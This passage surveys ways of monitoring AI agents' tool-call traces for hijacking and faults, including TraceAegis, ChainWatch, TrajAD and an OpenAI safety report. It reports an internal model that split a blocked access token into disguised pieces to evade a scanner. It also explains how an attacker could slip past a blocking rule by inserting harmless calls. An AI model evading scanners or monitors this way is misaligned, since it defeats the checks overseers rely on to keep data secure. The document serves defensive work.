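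Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis in a technology company's red-team exercise, in which staff attacked one of the company's own agents. The agent looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 crafted path anomalies (94.3%). The anomalies came from attacks that either moved the final report ahead of a verification stage or replaced a web reference with a script. The result supports using learned order for fixed workflows, but they give no false-positive rate for this exercise.

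*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) has a similar aim but much weaker evidence. It proposes a relay that converts each tool call into 20 features. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, would assign each call to one of six attack stages, from exploring the tools to sending data out. Five rules would then examine the last ten calls. Two of them would block the pending call, and the other three would warn a person.

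No one has yet built this system. Narayan and colleagues traced five documented attacks through the design, using feature values they chose themselves. In one scenario, a messaging server changes a tool's definition and redirects the user's messages. The analysis ends in a critical alert, but the only rule that fires is defined in the paper as producing a warning. The scenarios include no benign sessions. One blocking rule fires when an agent reads sensitive data and sends the same data in an outgoing message within five calls. An ordinary expense claim could also trigger this rule, and an attacker who knew the limit could avoid it by inserting a few harmless calls between the read and the message.

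### Finding the faulty step and pausing the agent

An alert is more useful if it identifies the step that went wrong. *TrajAD* fine-tunes a language model with four billion parameters to find the steps where faults occur, such as wrong arguments, pointless loops and failure to stop. The model checks a running trace at fixed intervals. When it finds a fault, the agent returns to the state before the faulty step and tries again.

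On a balanced test set, the model's F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty traces, was 0.818. It gave the right step and a roughly matching description of the error in 53.75% of cases, while models without this training stayed below 10%. In a domain missing from its training data, the figure fell to 38.25%. The faults were synthetic, since a language model continued each trace after the researchers inserted an error. Returning to the wrong step can leave the fault in place or discard good work, and a rollback cannot unsend an e-mail. This approach therefore suits agents whose actions can be undone, such as those that edit files in a test environment.

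OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that works on one task for long periods. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, but together they evaded the scanner. OpenAI chose to respond to such behaviour by pausing the session and asking the user.

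OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and the missed ones were all low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and acknowledges that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in the replay.

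The user is a good reviewer when an agent oversteps or an outsider hijacks it, because the user already knows what the task was, whereas Snowflake's reviewers had to consult the original requests and evidence of authorisation. But a user who is misusing the agent can approve the flagged action, so those cases have to go to a security team.

### Which combination suits which work

For narrow, repeated workflows such as expense claims, a learned model of call order is useful because normal traces resemble one another. It should be combined with exact checks on a few arguments, as in Praetor, so that catching trace B doesn't depend on an anomaly score. Operators can also remove some risks altogether. Snowflake cites a principle from Meta that the riskiest agents combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The expense assistant has all three,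 but restricting its mail to company addresses would remove one direct way for data to leave the company.

Learning the usual order of tool calls helps less with open-ended work, where almost any sequence can be legitimate. For this work, a language model that compares actions with the user's request is a better main detector, and statistical scores can help decide which sessions it checks first. A pause that the user can lift is more practical than an automatic block here, because false alarms will be frequent.

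Blocking a call in real time requires a decision before it runs. Fixed rules and small models are fast enough to check every call. A language model can check the few calls that are hard to reverse, such as `send_mail`, regardless of the session's anomaly score. For the expense assistant, this adds one check per claim, and the language model would check trace B even if it didn't look unusual.

A later audit can't prevent the first harmful action, but it leaves time for slower methods. Reviewers can read complete sessions, sample those that no detector flagged, and use Hodoscope to compare one month with the next. If they find that receipts have been causing the agent to send reports to outside addresses, they can add a rule that checks recipients and search older traces for the same pattern.
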